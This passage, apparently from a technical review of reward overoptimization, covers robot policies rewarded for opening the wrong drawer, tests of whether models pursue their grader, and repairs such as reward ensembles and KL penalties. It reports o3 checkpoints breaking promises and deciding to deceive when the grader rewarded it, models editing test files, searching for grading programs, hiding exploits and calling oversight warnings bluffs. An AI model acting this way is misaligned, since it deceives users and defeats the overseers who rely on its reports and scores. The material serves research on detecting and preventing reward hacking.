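Individual episodes from another set of runs are consistent with this. These runs started from a second policy, which had already had some training with both reward models. Luo and colleagues compared the same test episodes before and after five Robometer runs. Of the episodes that had failed for reasons other than the wrong drawer, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-drawer failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-drawer failures, while 50 wrong-drawer failures became successes. Training had mostly replaced ineffective attempts with effective ones, some of them on the wrong drawer.

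To test the size of the effect, Luo and colleagues reweighted the first policy's 512 episodes, choosing τ so that the mean Robometer score rose as much as it had in training. This predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-drawer failures by 7.2. Across all eight runs, they rose by 10.0 and 10.2 points. Changing the proportions of old behaviour therefore accounts for nearly all of the gain in success and about 70% of the growth in wrong-drawer failures. The reweighting leaves out any new behaviour that fine-tuning creates.

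### When success falls

Under strong optimization, the highest scores matter more than the mean scores, because exp(r/τ) gives them most of the weight. Luo and colleagues tested this in a more restricted experiment. They froze the robot's policy network, which turns random noise into movements, and trained only a selector that chose among 24 fixed noise sequences. The selector initially chose each sequence equally often, so training could only favour behaviour that was already common.

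In two runs with Robometer and the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 and from 14 to 53 out of 64 episodes, while successes fell from 12 to 4 and from 10 to 4. This is ordinary overoptimization, and it happened without the policy reaching unfamiliar situations. Wrong-drawer episodes received the highest scores, so selection favored them.

The restricted experiment also covered the stacking task described below and a second visual reward called LIV. Wrong-object failures clearly increased in 11 of its 29 settings. In the 26 settings where the tilt was defined, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the measured changes in wrong-object failures. Luo and colleagues again took the size of the reward gain from the training results, so this tests how well the tilt predicts how a known gain is divided among outcomes.

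### How good accuracy hid the error

Luo and colleagues measured Robometer's accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Robometer's AUROC was 0.850 on the initial policy's episodes, but it fell to 0.539, barely better than guessing, when the only failures included were wrong-drawer failures.

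The overall figure is an average over two kinds of failure. Of the 424 failures, 72 involved the wrong drawer and 352 did not, and Robometer separated successes from the latter with an AUROC of 0.914. Weighting each figure by its share of the failures gives

(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 = 0.850

Even if every wrong-drawer failure had scored higher than every success, the overall AUROC would still have been 0.76. A test set drawn from the initial policy contained plenty of these failures, but the AUROC averaged them with many easy failures, which hid the error. The easy failures also lowered the average reward, which allowed wrong-drawer failures to become more common.

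The success rate rose, so it did not reveal the problem either. This limits what we can conclude from the correlation that Lee and colleagues reported, because they judged policies by success, and a policy can succeed more often while also doing the wrong thing more often.

To test what Robometer had learned, Luo and colleagues changed the instruction and scored the same videos again. When the instruction was "pick up the cup", all scores fell to almost zero. When it was "open the top drawer", videos of the middle drawer being opened still averaged 0.75, while videos of the top drawer being opened averaged 0.60. Robometer's score depended on the kind of task but hardly at all on which drawer the instruction named.

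### Predictions before training

The rule needs only episodes from the initial policy, so researchers can test it before training. Luo and colleagues did this on a task in which a robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block and leave a decoy cube alone. The initial policy tended to choose a cube by its position. A wrong stack therefore mainly replaces a correct one, so the relevant comparison is between their scores.

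Robometer gave higher scores to stacks when the cube came from the second of the two positions. When the decoy was nearly the same red as the target cube, position affected the score more than which cube was stacked. Stacks made with a blue decoy scored low from either position. Luo and colleagues fixed a prediction for each of three arrangements before training on it.

| Position of the target | Decoy | Mean score, wrong stack | Mean score, correct stack | Predicted growth in wrong stacks | Wrong stacks before and after |
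|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Near-red | 0.67 | 0.55 | Yes | 20% → 69% |
| Second | Near-red | 0.52 | 0.73 | No | 18% → 0% |
| First | Near-red or blue | 0.45 | 0.67 | No | 18% → 0% |

All three predictions were correct. The arrangement with both decoys was the hardest test, because the near-red decoy was still in the favoured position in half the episodes. Calculating separately for each colour would have led to the prediction that the robot would increasingly choose the near-red decoy. Luo and colleagues reasoned that the policy chooses one position for both colours and that the blue decoy's low score would shift that choice towards the target, and wrong stacks did disappear with both colours.

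The stacking task also shows that using the rule requires someone to work out which outcomes compete, which can be difficult. In all three arrangements, wrong stacks scored above the average of all episodes, which was between 0.30 and 0.34. The rule would have been wrong twice if applied as in the drawer task. Fixing the predictions before training prevents a flexible choice of competing outcomes afterward, which could fit almost any result.

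Luo and colleagues propose the comparison as a routine check. Developers run the initial policy, label each episode's outcome and compare the mean scores. This took 120 to 512 episodes in their studies, while one training run took 5,040. The check was correct in all nine studies in which they fine-tuned the full policy, and they made seven of those predictions before training. However, the nine studies cover only two simulated tasks, with one to eight runs per reward. The three initial policies also failed most of the time. A policy that succeeds in most episodes would have a higher average reward, and a wrong outcome would be less likely to exceed that average.

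### Putting the other drawers back

If wrong-drawer failures grow because Robometer rewards the movement of the wrong drawer, removing that reward should stop the growth. Luo and colleagues removed it by changing the images that Robometer scored. After each episode, they copied the simulator's state, returned every object that the instruction did not name to its starting position, and rendered the frames again for Robometer to score. A robot that had opened the upper drawer now appeared beside an upper drawer that had not moved.

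The mean score of wrong-drawer failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, while the mean score of successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61. The check therefore predicted that wrong-drawer failures would not become more common. In three training runs, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9, about the same as with true completion as the reward. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had made wrong stacks more common, wrong stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%.

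Luo and colleagues ruled out the rendering itself as the cause by rendering the frames again without moving anything back, which increased wrong-object failures on both tasks. They also tried a simpler fix on the drawer task, giving no reward if any unnamed object moved more than 1 mm, but it failed. The initial policy had moved another drawer that far in 85 of its 88 successes, and training with this rule reduced successes to 25.

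Re-rendering needs no success or failure labels, but it does need a simulator and a list of the objects that the instruction names. That list supplies the distinction that Robometer had failed to learn.

Luo and colleagues also ran policies from the simulation on a real robot arm and cabinet, with 120 trials for each row of the table.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
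| Trained with Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained with true completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Trained with re-rendered frames | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Training with Robometer produced 14.2 points more wrong-drawer failures than training with true completion, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25 points. All the training took place in simulation, so the trials show that the learned behaviour carries over to a real robot, but they do not test training on real images. Robometer's scores suggest the same risk there. On videos of the initial policy's real trials, it gave wrong-drawer failures an average score of 0.59, compared with 0.34 for successes and 0.10 for all trials.

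### The drawer and the hand

The drawer policy games its reward in the weak sense, but it did not discover this behaviour during training, because it already opened the wrong drawer in one episode out of seven before it received any learned reward. Robometer also misgeneralized, since carrying out the wrong task earns no reward under the rule behind its training labels. However, the change in the policy did not cause this error. New labels on the later policy's behaviour could have revealed the problem, but so could labels on the initial policy's.

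The drawer experiments also provide clearer evidence than the 2017 robot hand. OpenAI's account leaves unclear how much the labels and the reward model each contributed to the hand's hovering. In the drawer experiments, the simulator recorded which drawer moved and nobody judged the episodes during training, so the policy had no evaluator to deceive.

Both repairs changed the images. OpenAI's white lines added depth information that evaluators could not get from the original image. The original drawer images already showed which drawer was open, and re-rendering worked by hiding the movement that Robometer had wrongly rewarded.

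## When a policy aims at its grader

The drawer policy opened the wrong drawer before it had received any learned reward, so its behaviour can be explained without assuming that it sought reward. The term "gaming" applies literally only when information about the grader (a reward model, a set of automatic tests or a person) helps to select the behaviour.

Three explanations can fit the same high-scoring misbehaviour. The first is blind reinforcement, in which the policy varies its outputs and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more frequent. The second is habit, in which the policy gives a trained response whether or not it is still rewarded. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that always marks difficult software tests to be skipped. The third, and the only one that is gaming in the strong sense, is pursuit, in which the policy represents what the grader rewards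 and chooses its behaviour accordingly.

If developers reverse the grader's rule and the policy can read a memo about the change, the explanations predict different behaviour. If blind reinforcement drives the behaviour, it changes gradually as new rewards arrive. If the behaviour is a habit, it continues until further training gradually removes it, or indefinitely if training is over. If the policy is pursuing reward, it changes its behaviour once it has read the memo, before it receives any reward under the new rule.

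### Intending a high score

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) makes this idea precise by defining intention. An agent intends to cause an outcome with an action if guaranteeing the same outcome under some other action would make that other action just as good. In one example, Bob sets fire to his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If he were going to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. If the car were certain to burn anyway, he would still want to start the fire, so destroying the car is a side effect.

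Their formal version uses a structural causal influence model, a diagram of causes and effects that contains chance events, a decision and the utilities that the agent tries to maximize. Write π for the agent's policy, π̂ for an alternative and U for total utility. The agent intends the outcomes of a set of variables Y if

E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U, with Y fixed at the values π would have given it]

and no smaller set satisfies the inequality. When it holds, bringing about Y was the whole advantage of π over π̂. The requirement for the smallest set keeps out side effects such as Alice's car.

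Suppose a reward model gives 0.9 to any answer containing a reference and 0.3 to any other. A policy whose utility is this score doesn't know the answer to a question. It can either admit this or invent a reference, which will also mislead the user, and it invents one. If the score were fixed at 0.9, admitting ignorance would be just as good, so the policy intends the high score. If software attached the same reference to the admission, that would also score 0.9, so the policy intends the reference too, as a means to the score. But if the user were certain to be misled either way, the admission would still score only 0.3, so misleading the user is a side effect, even if a predictable one.

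The full definition fixes outcomes only in particular circumstances, so it can exclude luck. If the grader sometimes breaks down and gives every answer 0.9, the policy doesn't intend its high score then, because the admission would have scored the same.

We can't simply read a utility function off a neural network's weights, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural test in which observers fix an outcome in the world and watch whether the policy changes what it does. The table applies this test to three imaginary policies that all normally invent references. One does so from habit, while the other two have a preference and admit ignorance when inventing a reference would gain them nothing.

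| What drives the policy | Software adds a reference to every answer | The grader gives every answer 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | Still invents references | Still invents references |
| A preference for references | Stops | Still invents references |
| A preference for high scores | Stops | Stops |

During training, all three produce the same outputs and earn the same scores. The behavioural test agrees with the original definition if the agent responds optimally to every such change and departs from its default only when doing so is strictly better. Real networks meet these conditions only roughly.

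Ward and colleagues apply the test to CoinRun, a video game in which researchers trained an agent with the coin always at the right end of the level. When the researchers placed the coin in front of the agent, the agent still went to the end of the level, so getting the coin had not been its reason for going there. An agent trained with coins in varied places did change course.

The test can mislead, as a case involving GPT-4 shows. The model translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. The addition may have alerted the model to what the text was about, or made harmlessness weigh more heavily against helpfulness. A naive reading of the test would instead imply that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, since it refused once the user had the knowledge. A changed response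 reveals an intention only if the intervention changed nothing else that affected the response.

### Giving a policy new beliefs about its grader

Højmark and colleagues tried to change only what models believed about the grader. They fine-tuned the models on synthetic documents, such as invented news articles, style guides and meeting transcripts, that treated some claim as true. They chose this over the simpler method of putting the claim in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve it or take it for a test. The documents described only what somebody preferred, and did not show AI systems acting on the preference, because a model could then have copied the behaviour without considering the grader.

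Changing one belief at a time turned out not to be enough. In early trials, a model that the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that European law required a certain coding style. It inferred that the leadership would endorse the law, and adopted the style. In the same way, a model that wants to help users might infer their wishes from the grader's. The final design therefore puts two parties in conflict. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code while users prefer single ones, and another copy learns the reverse. If R is the rate at which a copy uses double quotation marks, the measure is

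gap = logit R(grader wants double, users want single) − logit R(grader wants single, users want double)

where logit p = log[p/(1 − p)]. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The logarithm keeps the comparison fair when a rate starts close to 0% or 100% and has little room to move.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, to please the grader, another to please users and a third to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure correctly identified which party each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still favoured the grader slightly. They attribute this to how that version was trained, since the original model already favoured the grader, but the result is still a reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from a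 single gap.

### One training run of o3

The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers fine-tuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding styles and the 12 ordered pairs of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. They then tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

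On average, every gap in the grader's favour grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints, while gaps between the other parties changed relatively little. If later checkpoints had only learned the documents better, the other gaps should have grown too. The increase was clear on short Python tasks, but smaller and less certain on longer programming exercises and on tasks built around ethical dilemmas.

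Because quotation marks are harmless, Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment to test honesty. The model had to complete a coding task that required a restricted tool, but to get the necessary access rights, it had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and a leadership that demanded honesty, and the other set reversed the roles. The table gives the share of roughly 300 attempts in which the model broke its promise.

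| What the grader rewards, according to the documents | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |

The gap in log-odds is about 0.7 for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one. A second task, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, also produced a small gap early and a large one late. In one attempt, the late checkpoint recalled in its written reasoning that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure, predicted that the grader would fail an honest answer, and decided to deceive.

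The absolute rates are less informative than the gaps because both sets of documents pushed the early checkpoint well below its original rate of promise-breaking, probably by making honesty more salient. The researchers did not broadly check whether fine-tuning had changed the models in other ways. The evidence comes from a single training run, mostly on short tasks, with documents about an automatic code grader. It shows that reinforcement learning can train a model to pursue a grader's approval, but not how often this happens with a reward model fitted to human judgments.

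An earlier study, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), bears more directly on reward models. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues used synthetic documents to teach models what reward models prefer. According to Højmark and colleagues' summary, the models then generalized to acting on those preferences. Reinforcement alone can strengthen an exploit only after the policy has produced it and been rewarded, but a written description can direct a policy to an error it has never been rewarded for exploiting.

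### A reward hint against an instruction

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* (2026) describes a more direct test on checkpoints from o3's training. The prompt contains an instruction about which number to give and a hint that an odd number, which would violate the instruction, will earn reward. Answers that follow the hint count as gaming. Across different wordings of the instruction, the late checkpoint gamed more often than either the early checkpoint or the released version of o3.

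The model exploited the hint when the field containing it was named "reward", but not when the field had a name such as "cost" or "loss", which suggests that it was not simply following any hint that stood out. Names such as "score" and "grade" became more effective at prompting the exploit as training went on. The late checkpoint even followed a hint written in Brainfuck, an almost unreadable programming language, after decoding it through reasoning alone. It still exploited the hint some of the time when the prompt stated that doing so would be misaligned and unwanted, or warned that a human would review its reasoning. In some of those cases, it reasoned that the warning was probably a bluff.

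We would expect a policy that pursues reward to be sensitive to names in this way. However, when a prompt contains two incompatible instructions, the model also has to guess which one the writer meant. The fine-tuning experiments largely avoid this problem. Prompts can also mislead in the other direction, by hiding the pursuit of reward. In one transcript published by Højmark and colleagues, a model chose what users wanted because it reasoned that graders would reward that choice.

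None of this shows why a policy wants the reward. It may value reward for its own sake, or seek it to protect some other aim from being trained away. In the discussion of the toy environment, one participant argued that a policy with a hidden long-term aim was unlikely to expose itself by falling for such an obvious trap. The reply was that capabilities training had not penalized exposure, so even that kind of policy might take the reward. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, adds that several similar motivations are at least as plausible as reward-seeking. All of these motivations meet the criterion for strong gaming if beliefs about the grader guide the policy's behaviour, but they could lead to different behaviour once nobody is grading.

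### Reflex or pursuit

Some people who use these models every day doubt that pursuit of reward explains much of the models' behaviour. They find that in ordinary software work the models mostly do what they are asked and don't look for hidden tests or answer keys. The recurring faults, such as stock phrases and exaggerated reports of success, look more like reflexes. A model can agree that a user dislikes a phrase, explain why, and then use it again in the next paragraph, whereas a model adapting its behaviour to win approval should drop the phrase.

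This argument has a gap, because a model that learns the user dislikes a phrase has not necessarily learned anything about the grader used in training. A policy that still expected the grader to reward the phrase would also keep using it. The evidence from everyday use is anecdotal, and other heavy users report that models regularly cheat on programming tasks, particularly during long unsupervised runs.

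Models known to have learned to cheat provide a better test. Redwood Research had trained two models by reinforcement learning on programming tasks until they learned to pass by editing the test files. Højmark and colleagues measured how much these models' beliefs about the grader affected the way they built lists in Python. In gpt-oss-120b, the average shift toward the method the grader favoured was 33 percentage points before that training and 86 points after it. The documents never mentioned test files, so a narrow habit of editing test files can't explain the change.

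In the other model, Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points. This fits the reflex view better, because the model had learned to cheat but its coding style still depended little on what the grader rewarded. The two models were not tested on quite equal terms, since the documents were about OpenAI's grader and Kimi comes from another company.

Measurements inside models also count against the view that gaming is purely a reflex. Højmark and colleagues report Anthropic's finding that its model Claude Fable 5 represented easily hacked environments differently from others. When Anthropic altered the model's internal activity to counteract its representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor detected signs of unspoken grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes.

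Both views may be right about different settings. Some users notice that a model exploits a numerical score when they show it one, but respects the task's purpose when they give it the same criteria as guidance. If prompts that resemble graded exercises trigger score-seeking and ordinary conversations don't, laboratory tests will show more of it than most users see. Running the same task in both forms would test this.

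### Capability and adversarial Goodhart

In the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, as Gao and colleagues apply it to reward models, the policy actively manipulates the proxy. The policy's knowledge of an error is then part of why overrated outputs become common, whereas regressional and extremal errors don't depend on what the policy knows. Gao and colleagues judged their 2022 models too weak for such strategies, which is consistent with their finding that a larger policy overoptimized no more than a smaller one. They thought adversarial effects might come with abrupt changes.

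Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) showed in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* that a more capable policy can do more harm without any information about its grader. They trained agents on nine faulty programmed rewards in four simulated settings: road traffic, an epidemic, insulin treatment and an Atari game. They varied the size of the agents' networks by factors of 100 to 10,000. In five of the nine cases, optimizing the faulty reward lowered the true one, and in four of those the agent's behaviour changed suddenly as the networks grew.

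One of the sudden changes occurred in a traffic task where the faulty reward was average speed, as in the earlier example of blocked on-ramps. Smaller networks let the controlled cars merge, but larger ones held them on the ramp. This was gaming in the weak sense, because the policy observed only vehicle positions and speeds and so had no way to reason about a grader.

Greater capability sometimes improved results even under a faulty reward. In the Atari game, larger networks rewarded for surviving while shooting as little as possible flew more skilfully and also earned more of the true reward. Pan and colleagues still concluded that extrapolating visible trends can't catch every case, because an agent just below a threshold gives little sign of what a slightly larger one will do.

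### Looking for errors

A policy that aims at its grader can do harm only if the grader is wrong, because with an accurate grader, pursuing the score and pursuing the intended goal lead to the same behaviour. In the promise experiment, for example, when the documents described a grader that rewarded honesty, the late checkpoint broke its promise in 9% of attempts, compared with 24% for the early one. Greater sensitivity to the grader went with more honest behaviour.

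Such a policy is dangerous because it can look for errors deliberately instead of finding them by chance. Højmark and colleagues found that both the early and the late o3 checkpoints searched for the grading program and read it in up to a third of attempts on tests designed to reveal reward-seeking. They also cite an evaluation by the testing organization METR in which GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, hid exploits in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests it would have to pass.

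The exponential tilt shows how much this can matter. Suppose a reward model gives one worthless kind of answer a score of 1 and every other answer 0.5, and the KL penalty has a strength of 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of the worthless kind by exp(0.5/0.1), or about 148. If the initial policy produces it once in a million answers, its share after training is about 0.015%, which few people would notice. But if the initial policy has learned about the flaw from a document and already uses it in 1% of answers, the share after training is about 60%. The reward model and the penalty are the same in both cases, but the penalty does little in the second because it restrains only departures from the initial policy, which was already using the flaw.

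If developers had checked the reward model on 10,000 answers from a policy that had no information about the flaw, they would have had about a 1% chance of seeing even one example of it. The low error rate they measured would be a correct estimate for that policy's answers, but it would not predict the error rate for a policy that chooses answers because the reward model misgrades them.

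## What successful repairs reveal about the cause

Overoptimization requires both an error in the score and a policy that reaches it, so a change to either one can stop the same failure. Wang and colleagues sort repairs by whether they act on what the reward leaves out, on the strength of optimization, or on the way policy and evaluator adapt to each other, but a repair's success doesn't show that the part it changed was at fault. What a repair reveals about the cause depends on what it leaves unchanged and where it stops working.

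### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same output. Developers usually train them on the same comparisons from different random starting points. The models should agree on outputs whose quality the comparisons determine, but they may extrapolate differently on other outputs. An ensemble should therefore prevent overoptimization to the extent that the models' errors are specific to a single training run.

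Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores. One takes the mean, another takes the lowest score, and the third subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

combined score = mean − λ · variance

Suppose one member of a five-model ensemble gives a bad answer 5 points and the other four give it 1, while all five give a decent answer 1.5. The bad answer wins if the scores are averaged, 1.8 to 1.5. It loses if only the lowest score counts, 1 to 1.5, and it loses 0.52 to 1.5 if the mean is reduced by a variance penalty with λ = 0.5. If all five models gave the bad answer 5 points, it would win under all three methods.

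Coste and colleagues used a gold model with 7 billion parameters in place of human evaluators and, in some runs, reversed 25% of its labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. With best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 answers, they saw no overoptimization when they ranked answers by the ensemble's lowest score or by its mean score minus a variance penalty. When they ranked by the mean alone, the gold score eventually fell if the labels were noisy. Best-of-n sampling doesn't change the policy, so the first two methods can only have worked by lowering the scores of answers on which the ensemble's members disagreed.

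In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods reduced overoptimization but needed a small KL penalty (0.01) to eliminate it. A single reward model required a penalty 20 times as strong, which lowered the final gold score. When ensemble members were trained on noisy labels, the variance between their scores grew about 2.5-fold if the policy optimized their mean, but only by about 20% under the variance penalty. Optimizing the mean evidently led the policy to outputs that only some members scored highly.

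### Errors that all members share

The members in those experiments were built on the same pretrained language model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, also varied the pretraining. At each of three model sizes, they pretrained five language models with different random seeds, then made five reward models from each one for every task. The 25 reward models for a given task and size did about equally well on held-out comparisons. For example, the largest summarization models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. As misgeneralization predicts, two reward models with different pretraining still chose a different best answer out of 16 more than half the time, and their disagreement grew as a policy trained against one of them.

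Ensembles also worked better when their members came from different pretraining runs. With best-of-n sampling and the largest reward models, the summaries these ensembles selected beat those of the initial policy 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles that shared their pretraining and 85.3% for an average single model. All the reward models were trained on the same labels, so some of the errors must have come from the pretrained models.

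Even the more varied ensembles failed in several ways. A chatbot trained against one formatted about half its answers as lists, although only about 8% of the answers in the comparison data were lists. Lists were about as common among preferred answers as among rejected ones, so there was no obvious reason in the labels to reward them. Summaries doubled in length, though in this case the preferred summaries in the data had been slightly longer. When the reward was factual accuracy, summaries became short and left out numbers. In each case, all the ensemble members rewarded the change. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy had moved to a region far from the training data, where the members all extrapolated in the same wrong way.

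Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a formula for how much error remains. Suppose each of J reward models has errors with variance σ² and the average correlation between two models' errors is ρ. If the models share the same scale and have no individual offsets, then

variance of the mean error = σ² · [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J]

expected disagreement = σ² · (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

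In an ensemble of reward models, the variance of the mean's error and the expected disagreement between members add up to σ², the error variance of a single member. Error that the members share therefore stays in their mean but doesn't show up in their disagreement. With five members and uncorrelated errors, the mean keeps 20% of the error variance, and the expected disagreement is 0.8σ². With a correlation of 0.9, the mean keeps 92% and the expected disagreement drops to 0.08σ², so the members agree closely even though averaging removes little of the error. Adding members doesn't solve this, because the variance of the mean's error never falls below ρσ², where ρ is the correlation between the members' errors.

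Analyzing an ensemble's scores alone provably cannot reveal an error that all its members share. If every member gives lists an extra point, lists may really be a point better, or the members may all overrate them by a point. The scores are identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires outside evidence, such as a reliable check of the answers. A single stronger judge is not enough, because its own noise looks exactly like a shared error.

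This limit also appears in recent training runs. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a language model trained to solve mathematics problems using the combined judgments of several evaluator models as its reward. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, improved at first but fell with longer training, while the ensemble's reward kept rising. The same thing had happened with a single evaluator. The policy had learned patterns of bad reasoning that most of the evaluators rewarded.

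### Large rewards at a small distance

A KL penalty limits how far the policy can move towards the reward model's errors but does not correct them. It should work if the reward model is reliable near the initial policy. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that keeping the policy close to the initial one can fail to protect the intended reward when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme errors falls more slowly than any exponential.

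Their proof constructs a policy that exploits the tail. Choose a high threshold t and raise the total probability of outputs with a learned reward above t to c/t, leaving all other proportions unchanged. Each of these outputs contributes more than t, so the average learned reward rises by roughly c or more. The KL divergence is about

(c/t) · log[(c/t) / P₀(learned reward > t)]

where P₀ is the probability under the initial policy. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as t increases, however large c is.

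In the invented example below, the initial policy's learned reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for t ≥ 1. The intended reward always lies between −1 and 1.

| Threshold t | Share of outputs above t after training | Gain in learned reward | KL divergence | χ² divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 15 | 0.15 | 10⁵ |
| 1 million | 0.01% | 150 | 0.003 | 10¹⁰ |
| 1 billion | 0.0001% | 1,500 | 0.00005 | 10¹⁵ |

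In the first row, training has replaced only 1% of the outputs, so the intended reward can't have changed by more than 0.02. In the last row, the learned reward has risen by 1,500, but the policy and its intended reward have hardly changed. On the usual overoptimization curve, by contrast, the intended reward falls.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that ordinary training with a KL penalty would more likely increase both the reward and the divergence. A limit on the size of the learned reward would rule out the problem.

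The result is much better if the error has a light tail and is independent of the intended reward. If the intended reward also has no upper limit, loosening the KL penalty can raise it as far as one likes. Independence matters too. In one of the paper's examples, the reward model is right on average at every level of quality but makes large random errors on mediocre outputs and none on the rest, so the highest scores go almost entirely to mediocre outputs.

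Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in open reward models. Starling 7B's scores for 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B looked approximately normal, but the results for random token strings were ambiguous. They also searched deliberately for high-scoring strings, but a policy that produced the best one they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain only about 0.02 points of reward.

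If light tails are typical, extreme errors can't explain the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suspect that it comes from dependence between error and quality, where features that inflate the score also make the output worse. They also say that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones. Either way, they conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF works as well as it does with faulty rewards.

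### Penalties on the situations a policy reaches

In the table, chi-squared divergence grows as KL divergence shrinks, so limiting chi-squared divergence would block this exploit. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend this divergence and apply it to how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there. Nobody can calculate those frequencies directly in a complicated environment, so the researchers train a second network to tell the current policy's situations from the base policy's and use its output to estimate the divergence.

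The insulin controller's base policy had a true reward of −72.6 (in thousands), and training on the faulty reward without a penalty lowered this to −599. With a KL penalty on actions, the true reward was −73.4, slightly worse than the base policy's. A KL penalty on visits achieved −48.9 and a chi-squared penalty on visits −47.6, close to the −43.4 of a policy trained on the true reward. Penalizing visits instead of actions helped much more here than changing the divergence.

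For a chatbot that gives a single answer, penalties on visits and on actions are equivalent. The chi-squared penalty gave a median gold score of 16.94 and the KL penalty 16.81, compared with 16.37 for the base policy and 9.16 for training without a penalty. Scores under the KL penalty had a standard deviation of 0.27 between runs, so the 0.13 difference between the two penalties is small. In a simulated pandemic, a KL penalty on visits did better than either chi-squared version. The results with penalties all use the best penalty strength for each method, which the researchers could identify only because they knew the true reward.

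These experiments also weaken the case for inferring a failure's cause from what fixes it. In the traffic, pandemic, insulin and gridworld tasks, people wrote the faulty reward as a formula, so there was no reward model to misgeneralize. Penalties on the policy still prevented the failure, as they did for the chatbot, whose reward was learned. The success of these penalties therefore can't show whether a reward is faulty because a network extrapolated badly or because someone wrote the wrong formula.

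### A reward model that receives the policy's hidden states

Other repairs assume that the reward model falls behind as the policy changes. Importance weighting gives old labels new weights, and online relabelling collects fresh labels. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, January 2026) introduced R2M, a method that uses the policy's hidden states, the internal activations it computes while processing an answer.

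A small attention layer combines these activations with the reward model's own representation of the text. After each policy update, R2M retrains only this layer and the reward model's final scoring layer. It needs no new human labels because it treats the highest-scoring answer to each prompt as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. A second loss term pushes the scores of the answers to each prompt further apart.

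The table gives results for policies trained with the reinforcement learning algorithm RLOO. The chat figures are win rates on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, adjusted for answer length.

| Reward model | Chat, Llama 3 8B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 22.9% | 42.3% |
| Frozen | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Only the scoring layer retrained | 31.0% | 66.9% |
| R2M without retraining | 24.4% | 50.6% |
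| R2M | 34.5% | 81.6% |

When the researchers replaced the hidden states with random noise, the chat result fell to 25.4%, so the hidden states carry useful information. They may help by tracking the policy as it changes, but they also give the reward model a second language model's representation of the answer, which could be useful even if the policy never changed. Testing hidden states from a frozen copy of the initial policy would distinguish these explanations.

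The reward model's accuracy also suggests a general improvement. On a fixed set of test comparisons, it rose from 72.3% for the original reward model to 78.6% for R2M after training with Llama 3. If the reward model had only caught up with the policy, it would have improved mainly on the policy's latest answers. Training with the frozen reward model had also improved the policy, so these win rates show R2M improving a training run that already worked rather than reversing a decline.

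R2M's labels limit what it can correct. If the reward model gives its highest score to an answer that people would reject, retraining treats that answer as the preferred one. The hidden states may change the ranking before this happens, but nobody outside the system checks the result.

### Several cures for the same failures

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared repairs on three failures. They trained a policy, the "hacker", to find answers that a frozen reward model overrated. A classifier, the "auditor", learned to recognize these answers from the reward model's internal activations. During the main training, the auditor's output reduced the reward for suspicious answers. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B.

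| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Answer length (tokens) | Cheating on code tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% |
| No repair | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% |
| KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 261 | 43.7% |
| Mean of an ensemble | 49.8% | 66.9 | 219 | 40.6% |
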